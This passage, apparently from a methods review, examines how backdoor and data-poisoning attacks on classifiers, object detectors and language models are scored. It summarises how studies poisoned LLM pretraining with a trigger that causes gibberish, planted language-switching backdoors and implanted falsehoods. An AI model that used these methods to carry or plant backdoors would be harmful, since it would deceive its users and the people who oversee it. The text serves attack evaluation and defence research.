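Jordan found larger genuine differences between runs when the test images were unlike the training images. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, he estimated a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Triggered images are also unlike a clean model's training images, so the clean-model control may vary more between runs than clean accuracy does, and one clean model may not be enough.

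### Attacks that work in one run and fail in the next

Success rates can be as steady as clean accuracy. Tajalli and colleagues retrained four targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, using five seeds in all. For three of them, clean accuracy and success rate varied by less than 0.5 points. The final convolutional layer's response to the trigger varied more, typically by about 17% of its average.

Other attacks are much less reliable. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) examines attacks on systems where several organisations jointly train one model, each holding different information about the same cases. Some of these attacks succeed or collapse depending on the random seed, or work after one pass through the data and fail after the next. An attack may look successful only because training happened to stop after a pass when it worked.

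A few runs may not be enough to average out this variation. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) compares defences against backdoors in federated systems that detect network intrusions. The attack's success rate against one defence was 36% with three seeds and 48% with six. On another dataset, a large gap between methods appeared with three seeds but disappeared with six.

The standard error of an average over $m$ runs is the standard deviation between runs divided by $\sqrt{m}$. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 11.5 points for an average of three runs and 8.2 for six. Testing each model on more images would not reduce either figure.

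### One of the better poison sets

The no-label attack by Wang and colleagues chooses images using K-means, which starts from random group centres and can produce different groups from different starts. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, it usually produced much purer poison sets than random selection would, but occasionally produced one with a class consistency rate (CCR) of only about 20%.

Wang and colleagues compare a good clustering case, with a CCR of 86.93%, and a bad one, with a CCR of 45.48% and a weaker backdoor. Their main CIFAR-10 results for clustering use the good case. The pseudo-target rate of 98.80% against SimCLR therefore shows what clustering can achieve when it goes well, but is a poor guide to what an attacker should expect from a single attempt. The sampling error of that rate is only about 0.1 points, but it covers only the choice of test images.

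A mean and standard deviation over many poison sets would be more informative, but they can mislead when the runs fall into two groups. Suppose eight poison sets out of ten give a rate of 95% and the other two give 15%. The mean is 79% and the standard deviation is 32 points, but no run comes close to 79%. Listing every run's result would show that the attack usually works but sometimes fails badly. An attacker who can release the dataset only once would care more about that chance of failure than the mean.

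The attacker cannot discard the bad sets, because calculating CCR requires labels. Wang and colleagues present contrastive selection as the more stable method because it always picks the same images for a given encoder. But the attacker's encoder also comes from a training run, and the table shows how the pseudo-target rate against SimCLR changed with the method used to train it.

| Attacker's encoder | Clustering | Contrastive |
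|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 98.80% | 88.21% |
| MoCo v2 | 94.44% | 86.52% |
| BYOL | 92.5% | 97.24% |
| Barlow Twins | 84.80% | 59.16% |

The rates for contrastive selection span 38 points, and those for clustering span 14. These ranges show that the second-to-last step still varies a lot when the randomness is removed from the last step. They don't establish that clustering is more stable, because each of its rates may also come from one of its better runs.

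Scores can vary with both the attacker's selection of poison samples and the victim's training. An evaluator could separate the two sources by creating several poison sets and training several victim models on each. Variation among models trained on the same set would come from the victim's training, and any additional variation between sets would come from the attacker's selection.

### When the victim retrains the encoder

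Many developers fine-tune the whole network on their labelled data instead of fitting a linear probe to a frozen encoder. Wang and colleagues tested this on their backdoored SimCLR models, with 30 passes through the labelled images on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet-100.

| Images | How the attacker chose | Pseudo-target rate, frozen | Pseudo-target rate, fine-tuned | Triggered accuracy, frozen | Triggered accuracy, fine-tuned |
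|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clustering | 98.80% | 83.15% | 11.02% | 24.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 88.21% | 70.36% | 19.59% | 35.25% |
| ImageNet-100 | Clustering | 40.30% | 4.18% | 34.74% | 57.98% |
| ImageNet-100 | Contrastive | 74.46% | 24.57% | 19.34% | 49.12% |

Fine-tuning left strong backdoors on CIFAR-10 but removed most of the clustering attack's effect on ImageNet-100. Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 64.14% after fine-tuning, and the trigger lowered it by 6.2 points, little more than the roughly 5 points by which the patch alone seems to lower accuracy. The remaining pseudo-target rate of 4.18% is also not far above the 2.5% rate for "vacuum cleaner" in one of Saha and colleagues' clean models.

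A linear probe favours the attacker because it leaves the encoder as it was after training on the poisoned data. When the encoder places triggered images of every class in the same region, the probe has to give them the same label, because it can only draw boundaries between representations and cannot move them apart.

Fine-tuning changes the encoder as well. The labelled images do not contain the trigger, so training on them does not directly penalise a response to it. But learning to separate the classes can also change the parameters that link the trigger to one region. The smaller share of poison on ImageNet-100 (0.6%, against 6% on CIFAR-10) may have made that link easier to break, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

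Fine-tuning also changed the ranking of the attacks. With a frozen encoder, an attacker who knew the labels did at least as well as one who poisoned the same class without knowing them. After fine-tuning, the attack with labels had a pseudo-target rate of 67.57% on CIFAR-10 and 19.54% on ImageNet-100, below contrastive selection on both. There is only one result for each, so this could be due to chance variation in training.

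The 83.15% on CIFAR-10 applies to one way of fine-tuning, and other settings might give quite different results. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which suitable settings removed almost all existing backdoors, so a victim who trained for longer or at a higher learning rate might have removed more of this one.

### How much poison

Wang and colleagues also varied the poison rate on CIFAR-10 from 2% to 10%. Both selection methods kept a pseudo-target rate above 50% throughout. Contrastive selection came close to 100% at high poison rates, while clustering worked best between 3% and 6% and then weakened. At 10%, the poison set is as large as a whole class, so clustering has to use one of the larger groups, which tend to be less pure.

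The main results use a poison rate of 6%, where clustering leads contrastive selection by more than ten points against SimCLR. At 10%, contrastive selection would lead, so a comparison at a single poison rate can favour either method, depending on the rate chosen.

The same poison rate can also mean a different attack on a different dataset. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences for *SoK* and found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates. They point out that each CIFAR-100 class makes up only 1% of the data, so an attack that poisons images from a single class cannot reach 5%. On CIFAR-10, 5% would cover half a class.

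Some attacks barely work until the poison set reaches a certain size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports this for a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a language model. In a first test with one seed, the attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with 10 poisoned examples and 100% of the time with 25, so an evaluator who tried only 10 would have thought it harmless. The paper notes that one seed is not enough to tell whether success jumps between those sizes or rises gradually and varies greatly from run to run.

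### Which class

The score depends on which class the attacker targets as well as on the amount of poison. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) studies training sets in which only 250 CIFAR-10 images have labels. During training, the network labels the other images itself whenever it is confident enough. The attacker chooses a target class, adds a trigger to unlabelled images from that class, and may also change the pixels to make the images harder to recognise.

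When the attacker added only the trigger, the success rate averaged 73.7% but varied widely between classes. When the attacker also made a weak change to the pixels, the attack did well on several classes but poorly on aeroplanes, cars and ships. With a moderate change, it worked on every class tested and its success rate averaged 93.6%, but with a strong change it failed.

Connor and Emanuele suggest that the network can recognise images from some classes by their distinctive features, without relying on the trigger. A moderate change makes the trigger more useful to the network, but a strong one makes the network give the poisoned images many different labels, so the trigger is no longer associated with any one class.

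Each class was attacked only once, so some of the variation between classes could be variation between runs. However, cars and ships were also hard to attack with a different method, which blends images of two classes. This makes it more likely that some classes really are harder to attack than others. When the attacker has no labels, the class changes with the poison set, so differences between classes add to the variation between attempts.

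Attack success also depended on the poison rate and the training method. With the moderate change, attacks failed when fewer than 0.6% of the images (300 images) were poisoned. At 1%, an attack on aeroplanes succeeded 99.62% of the time against FixMatch, the training method used in most of the experiments, but only 59.45% of the time against a similar method called UDA. FixMatch trains on the single class that the network rates most probable, while UDA keeps the probabilities for all classes.

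The success rate against FixMatch typically stayed low for much of training and then rose rapidly, so stopping a little earlier could turn a successful attack into a failed one. Connor and Emanuele warn against drawing strong conclusions from single runs. When they varied the number of labelled images, the success rate was lowest at the middle setting, 4,000 labels, and they suggest that averaging several runs might remove the dip.

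### What an average over images hides

An average success rate can also combine images that are easy to attack with ones that are hard. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied attacks that use no trigger and aim to make a model give one test image a chosen wrong label. They tried to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes classified as each of the other nine classes, and trained eight models for every pair of photograph and target class.

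The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, which is below the rate for most of the 900 combinations and far above the rate for the hard ones. All eight attempts succeeded for 58.67% of the combinations, while fewer than 40% of attempts succeeded for another 17.44%.

Xu and colleagues argue that evaluators should test attacks on the hardest images, because security depends on the worst case. They find these images without running an attack, by measuring how consistently clean networks classify each image correctly during training, across 100 runs. Among images of planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 most consistently classified and 93.83% of the time on the 50 least consistently classified.

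That comparison uses only the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between consistency and success was −0.14 for the same attack and −0.51 for another. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, consistency did not reliably predict success. The evidence that images differ in difficulty is therefore stronger than the evidence that consistency can identify the hard ones.

The argument applies only partly to untargeted attacks. Xu and colleagues exclude backdoors because their difficulty depends largely on the trigger and less on the test image. An untargeted attacker also wants as many errors as possible, on any images, so the average over all images measures the attacker's success. Scoring only the hardest images would understate the damage.

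But averages can hide differences between images. Suppose triggered accuracy on a set of road-sign images is 40% in every run. The same 60% of images might fail every time, or each image might fail in 60% of the runs. Only in the first case could someone predict which signs a newly trained model would misread. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by training several models and recording the result for each triggered image. Jordan did this for ordinary images with 60,000 networks. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly.

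### Why there is no agreed threshold for success

Researchers have not agreed on a rate above which an untargeted attack counts as successful. One difficulty is that the same rate means different things on different datasets. A pseudo-target rate of 10% could come from scattered errors on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-100 it would mean that one class receives far more than an even share of the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues call the 24.57% that remained after fine-tuning on ImageNet-100 "nontrivial", but they give no threshold for that term.

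A threshold would also have to specify the victim's training. At a 50% threshold, contrastive selection on ImageNet-100 would pass with a frozen encoder (74.46%) and fail after fine-tuning (24.57%), even though the attacker did the same thing in both cases.

Incomplete reporting makes agreement harder. Abad and colleagues found that attack success rates were reported for about 65% of the defences published at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only about 48% and 39%. Without clean accuracy, a reader cannot tell whether a low success rate means that the attack failed or that the model is poor at its task. *When Does Trust Help?* describes a dataset on which the attack rarely succeeded against an undefended system because the classifier was weak.

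Nor does a low rate prove that an attack is harmless, as Riaz and Yu show in *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026).

How much damage counts as success also depends on what the attacker wants and what the victim can tolerate. An attacker who wants to discredit a photo-sorting service may need thousands of errors, while one who wants to cause a crash may need only one misread sign. A system's owner can set a limit, such as an error rate at most 2 percentage points higher when the trigger is present. Checking this would take enough test images to keep the sampling error well below 2 points, and enough training runs to show how often a new model would exceed the limit.

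## Scoring untargeted damage when the outputs are not classes

A limit on the error rate only makes sense if each answer is either right or wrong. That is true of a classifier, but an object detector can draw any number of boxes on an image. It might find seven of nine road signs, mislabel one of them and draw a box around a shadow. A language model can summarise the same report well in thousands of ways. Triggered accuracy is undefined for these models because no input has a single right class. There is also no pseudo-target class, because the outputs can't be counted as one class per input to find the most common one.

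### A success score between 0 and 1

Fendley and colleagues extend the success rate to such systems with a success function $F$, which the attacker chooses. It compares an output with a reference answer and returns a number from 0 (the attack failed) to 1 (it succeeded). The attack success rate is the average over the $n$ triggered test inputs:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F\big(y_i, f(T(x_i))\big).$$

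If $F$ is 1 when the output differs from $y$ and 0 otherwise, this is the untargeted success rate of a classifier. The same rule is useless for text. Almost every good summary, for example, differs from the reference somewhere, so even a clean model would score close to 100%. The evaluator needs an $F$ that measures how bad the output is, such as one minus a quality score.

One of the review's examples is an attack that makes a model write toxic text, where $F$ measures how toxic each output is. Suppose four replies score 0, 0, 0.7 and 0.9. Their average is 0.4, the same as for four replies that each score 0.4, even though the first model wrote two strongly toxic replies and the second wrote four mildly toxic ones. Reporting the share of outputs above a stated threshold would distinguish the two models. The review also says that a score such as 0.5 can represent either uncertainty about whether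 the attack succeeded or the strength of the behaviour.

This $F$ does not depend on the input, but a grader judging whether a summary is faithful needs the source document as well as the reference summary.

For ordinary inputs, Fendley and colleagues replace clean accuracy with a "clean performance metric", the average of whatever quality score suits the task.

### Objects that vanish

Object detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP). A detector draws boxes and gives each a class and a confidence. A box is correct if it overlaps a true object of its class closely enough. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found. Accepting less confident boxes usually raises recall but lowers precision. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, with zero for levels the detector never reaches, so a detector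 that draws no boxes scores 0. mAP is the mean of average precision over classes and, on the widely used COCO photographs, over ten overlap requirements from 50% to 95%.

In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) put a white patch on randomly selected objects in 5% of the training data and shrank those objects' boxes to zero width and height. At test time they put the patch on every object, covering 1% of its box. They also tested clean models, so readers can calculate the corrected drop from the paper's results.

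| Detector | Clean model, no patch | Clean model, patch | Poisoned model, no patch | Poisoned model, patch | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 35.2 | 36.9 | 10.6 | 24.1 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 7.7 | 27.0 |
| TOOD | 41.7 | 39.2 | 41.1 | 13.5 | 25.1 |

The patch alone lowered the clean detectors' scores by only 2 to 4 points, so the poisoning accounts for most of the damage. The attack reduced detection of medium-sized objects proportionally more than detection of small or large ones. On Faster R-CNN, for example, average precision fell by 81% for medium objects and 64% for small ones. On a small object the patch is only about three pixels wide, which may be too small for the detector to recognise reliably.

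mAP does not show whether the detector missed objects or mislabelled them. Consider an invented test with ten stop signs and ten speed-limit signs, at a single overlap requirement. The detector goes wrong on four stop signs and gets everything else right.

| What happens to the four stop signs | AP, stop | AP, speed limit | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Labelled "speed limit", with less confidence than any real one | 60% | 100% | 80% |
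| Labelled "speed limit", with more confidence than any real one | 60% | 71% | 66% |

The first two rows have the same mAP, but a car might drive past a sign it missed and slow down for one it misread. *BadDet* (2022) treats these errors as different attacks, each with its own metrics. A trigger can make an object disappear, change the label of one object or of every object in the image, or produce an object that isn't there. *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) reports a success rate for making objects disappear or appear, which exceeded 92% on COCO with a poison rate of 5%.

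An evaluator can build a table like the earlier table of answers, with one row for each true object and an added column for "no box". Boxes that match no object need a separate count. An attack like Luo and colleagues' should put most of its errors in the "no box" column. They call it untargeted because it has no target label, but they did choose the kind of failure it causes.

### Counting gibberish

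The nearest equivalent for a language model is a trigger that makes it write nonsense. The attacker doesn't care what kind of nonsense it is, as long as the text is useless. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

They measured the nonsense by its perplexity. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, the perplexity under a scoring model $m$ is

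$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln m(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

If $m$ gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Predictable text has low perplexity, and random text has very high perplexity.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary document, the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. They trained every configuration with three seeds, for 72 models in all.

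Each model continued 300 held-out text excerpts with and without the trigger, and the score was the rise in the continuations' average perplexity when the trigger was present. A rise of more than 50 counted as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably degraded by then. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

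The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poison rate therefore predicted success poorly, and the number of poisoned documents predicted it much better. The same was true when GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

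A rise in perplexity has no natural maximum, so it is not a success rate. Tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, roughly the size used for the poison, would have a perplexity of about 200,000 or more under any model with that vocabulary. The poisoned models' continuations had perplexities in the hundreds, so they were either far less random than the poison text or random on only some prompts. An average rise of 200 could come from a moderate change on every prompt or a huge one on a few.

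An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), avoided this problem by counting gibberish responses. It classed a response as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100 under a separate model, Llama-3-8B-instruct. This success function returns only 0 or 1, so its average is the share of gibberish responses. With the trigger, this share was as high as 100% for poisoned models, even after they were trained to be chatbots. The study also tested clean models with the trigger and poisoned models without it.

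The clean-model control matters here because an unfamiliar string can disrupt a model even without a backdoor. In curves Anthropic published for the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity starts at about 200 to 350 with the trigger, against 25 to 50 without it. Perplexity with the trigger then falls, and rises again when the backdoor takes hold. By the threshold of 50, the attack would have succeeded before the model had seen much poison. Another published chart shows almost no rise this early, so the size of the effect is unclear. The runs with 100 poisoned documents serve as a rough control at the end of training, since the trigger hardly affected them.

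### What perplexity misses

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not how good it is. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Suppose a scoring model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.001 and the other five words 0.5 each. The perplexity is 5.6, compared with 2 if the last word were as predictable as the rest. Both are far below any threshold for gibberish, and one false word would raise the perplexity of a longer answer even less.

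Repetition can also hide damage, because a model stuck on one phrase produces useless text that is easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues show a roughly similar response from an attack meant to make the model obey harmful requests. The model gave no coherent harmful answer but kept returning to the same meaningless phrase. This attack could count as a failure on a score for harmful content, and perplexity might not register the damage either.

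Correct text can have high perplexity if it is unusual, such as a list of part numbers or a rare chemical name. Perplexity also depends on the scoring model. Fluent German would have very high perplexity under a model trained only on English, but not under a multilingual one. For their language-switching attack, Souly and colleagues therefore measured the share of responses that changed language. They also tested a similar-looking false trigger to check that only the real one activated the backdoor.

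Souly and colleagues do not name the model they used to compute perplexity. Their threshold is a rise in perplexity of 50, while Zhang and colleagues use a perplexity of 100, so their results are not directly comparable. An evaluator who reports perplexity should name the scoring model, use the same one for clean and poisoned models, and include some of the outputs.

### General damage to a language model

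Perplexity has another use in trigger-free poisoning. Here the evaluator gives the poisoned model ordinary human text and measures how well it predicts that text. A high value now means a worse model, not stranger output. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compare this perplexity with that of a clean model of the same design, trained on the same number of tokens with the same schedule:

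$$\Delta = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{clean}}} - 1.$$

If the clean model's perplexity is 20 and the poisoned model's is 21, the relative increase $\Delta$ is 5%. $\Delta$ is the counterpart of the relative accuracy drop used for classifiers.

They found that $\Delta$ grows roughly as $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. They were surprised that $a$ was not a whole number, because theory suggests it should be 2. A fully trained clean model is at a smooth minimum of the loss, so a little poison should shift its parameters in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and raise the loss roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. They prove this for smooth losses and propose that rare, extreme examples in the data make the exponent differ from 2. This explanation is exact in a simplified regression model but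 only a hypothesis for language models.

They used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, so estimating the damage at those lower rates depends on the exponent $a$. Suppose $\Delta$ is 1% at a poison rate of 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, $\Delta$ would be 0.1% if $a$ is 1, but only 0.01% if $a$ is 2. They also found that both constants change with model size and during training, so a curve fitted to one model at one checkpoint is a weak basis for predicting the damage to another.

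### Task accuracy and its control

Multiple-choice tests give a language model a fixed list of answers, so ordinary accuracy can be used. Tian and Rizoiu used MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions across many subjects. After they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false capitals, its accuracy was 4.39 points below that of the original model, but only 0.31 points below that of a model trained the same way on true capitals. Most of the loss therefore came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods, and chance could explain the 0.31-point gap.

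Their average also hides large losses in single subjects, such as 12.0 points on global facts and 10.4 on anatomy. These figures compare the poisoned model with the original, so they too include the effect of extra training. The abstract algebra score fell by at least 10 points both after training on false capitals and after training on a false fact about the spleen, which suggests general forgetting.

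Comparing the poisoned model with a clean control can even reverse the conclusion. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with and without poison, then tested the original and both fine-tuned versions on 100 school science questions. The original got 95% right, the poisoned model 75% and the model fine-tuned without poison 50%. Compared with the original, the poison seems to have lowered accuracy by 20 points, but the poisoned model scored 25 points higher than the clean control. Some of the loss came from grading, because the fine-tuned models often didn't give the letter answer the test required.

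*PoisonForge* (2026) compares 12 models before and after poisoning on three such tests. The average absolute difference was 1.0 point, and the poisoned model did slightly better in 16 of the 36 comparisons. This shows that the attack leaves general ability intact, as high clean accuracy does for a classifier, but it doesn't show that the attack succeeded.

Basing a decision on the model's answers also gives countable outcomes. In Tian and Rizoiu's game, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is among certain cities. A fixed rule then uses the answers to pick one of eight cities, so each result is the true capital, the false capital planted in training or some other city. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy was 26.4 points lower after training on the falsehood than after training on the truth, but it picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often. The other 16.1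 points went to cities that were neither the true capital nor the planted one. The targeted falsehood therefore also did untargeted damage, which a test for the planted answer alone would have missed.

### Grading free text

Some damage shows only in free text, which a person or a program has to grade. The easiest method is to search for a word. Tian and Rizoiu rejected this for the capitals because one response can name both the true and the false capital. In another experiment, they trained models on Facebook posts that falsely claimed more than 180 arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Some of the 15 did not include the inflated number, so a search for "183" would have missed them.

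Overlap scores have a different weakness. One such score, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that an output shares in order with a reference text. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) studies triggers that make a model write long summaries when the user asked for short ones. The table shows its results for a clean model on legal documents. A judge model also rated each summary from 1 to 5 against the source document.

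| Request to the clean model | Reference summary | ROUGE-L | Relevance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | Short | 0.257 | 3.629 | 4.287 |
| Short summary, with trigger | Long | 0.216 | 3.642 | 4.286 |
| Long summary | Long | 0.440 | 3.899 | 4.317 |

ROUGE-L is lower with the trigger, but the judge's ratings barely change. ROUGE-L probably fell because the clean model still wrote a short summary, which the evaluation compared with a long reference. It would be a mistake to read the lower score as damage. The judge's ratings are also hard to interpret, because long summaries scored higher for relevance. They may be more relevant, or the judge may favour length, which would raise the ratings for an attack that makes responses longer.

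Human graders can agree closely when the question is narrow. Two annotators sorted 660 of the answers about capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's study into six categories, such as "truth" and "injected falsehood", and agreed on 656. Graders would probably agree less often on whether a summary is good, and two graders who agree on any question can both be wrong.

Grading errors distort a success rate in a predictable way. Suppose a grader flags a share $s$ of the bad outputs and, by mistake, a share $u$ of the good ones. If the true share of bad outputs is $r$, the measured share is

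$$r_{\text{measured}} = s\,r + u\,(1-r).$$

Suppose the scoring method flags 95% of bad outputs ($s = 0.95$) and 5% of good ones ($u = 0.05$). A poisoned model whose outputs are bad 10% of the time then scores 14.0%, and a clean model at 2% scores 6.8%, more than three times its true rate. But the difference between the scores is 7.2 points, close to the true 8, because false alarms add nearly the same amount to both.

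Grading errors cancel only if the grader makes the same kinds of error on both models. A judge model that sees the trigger might react to it, so the evaluator should remove the trigger before grading. Human graders shouldn't know which model wrote a text, a rule that Tian and Rizoiu followed. The evaluator can estimate $s$ and $u$ for a judge model by having people grade a sample of the same outputs, with enough from each model to check whether the error rates match.
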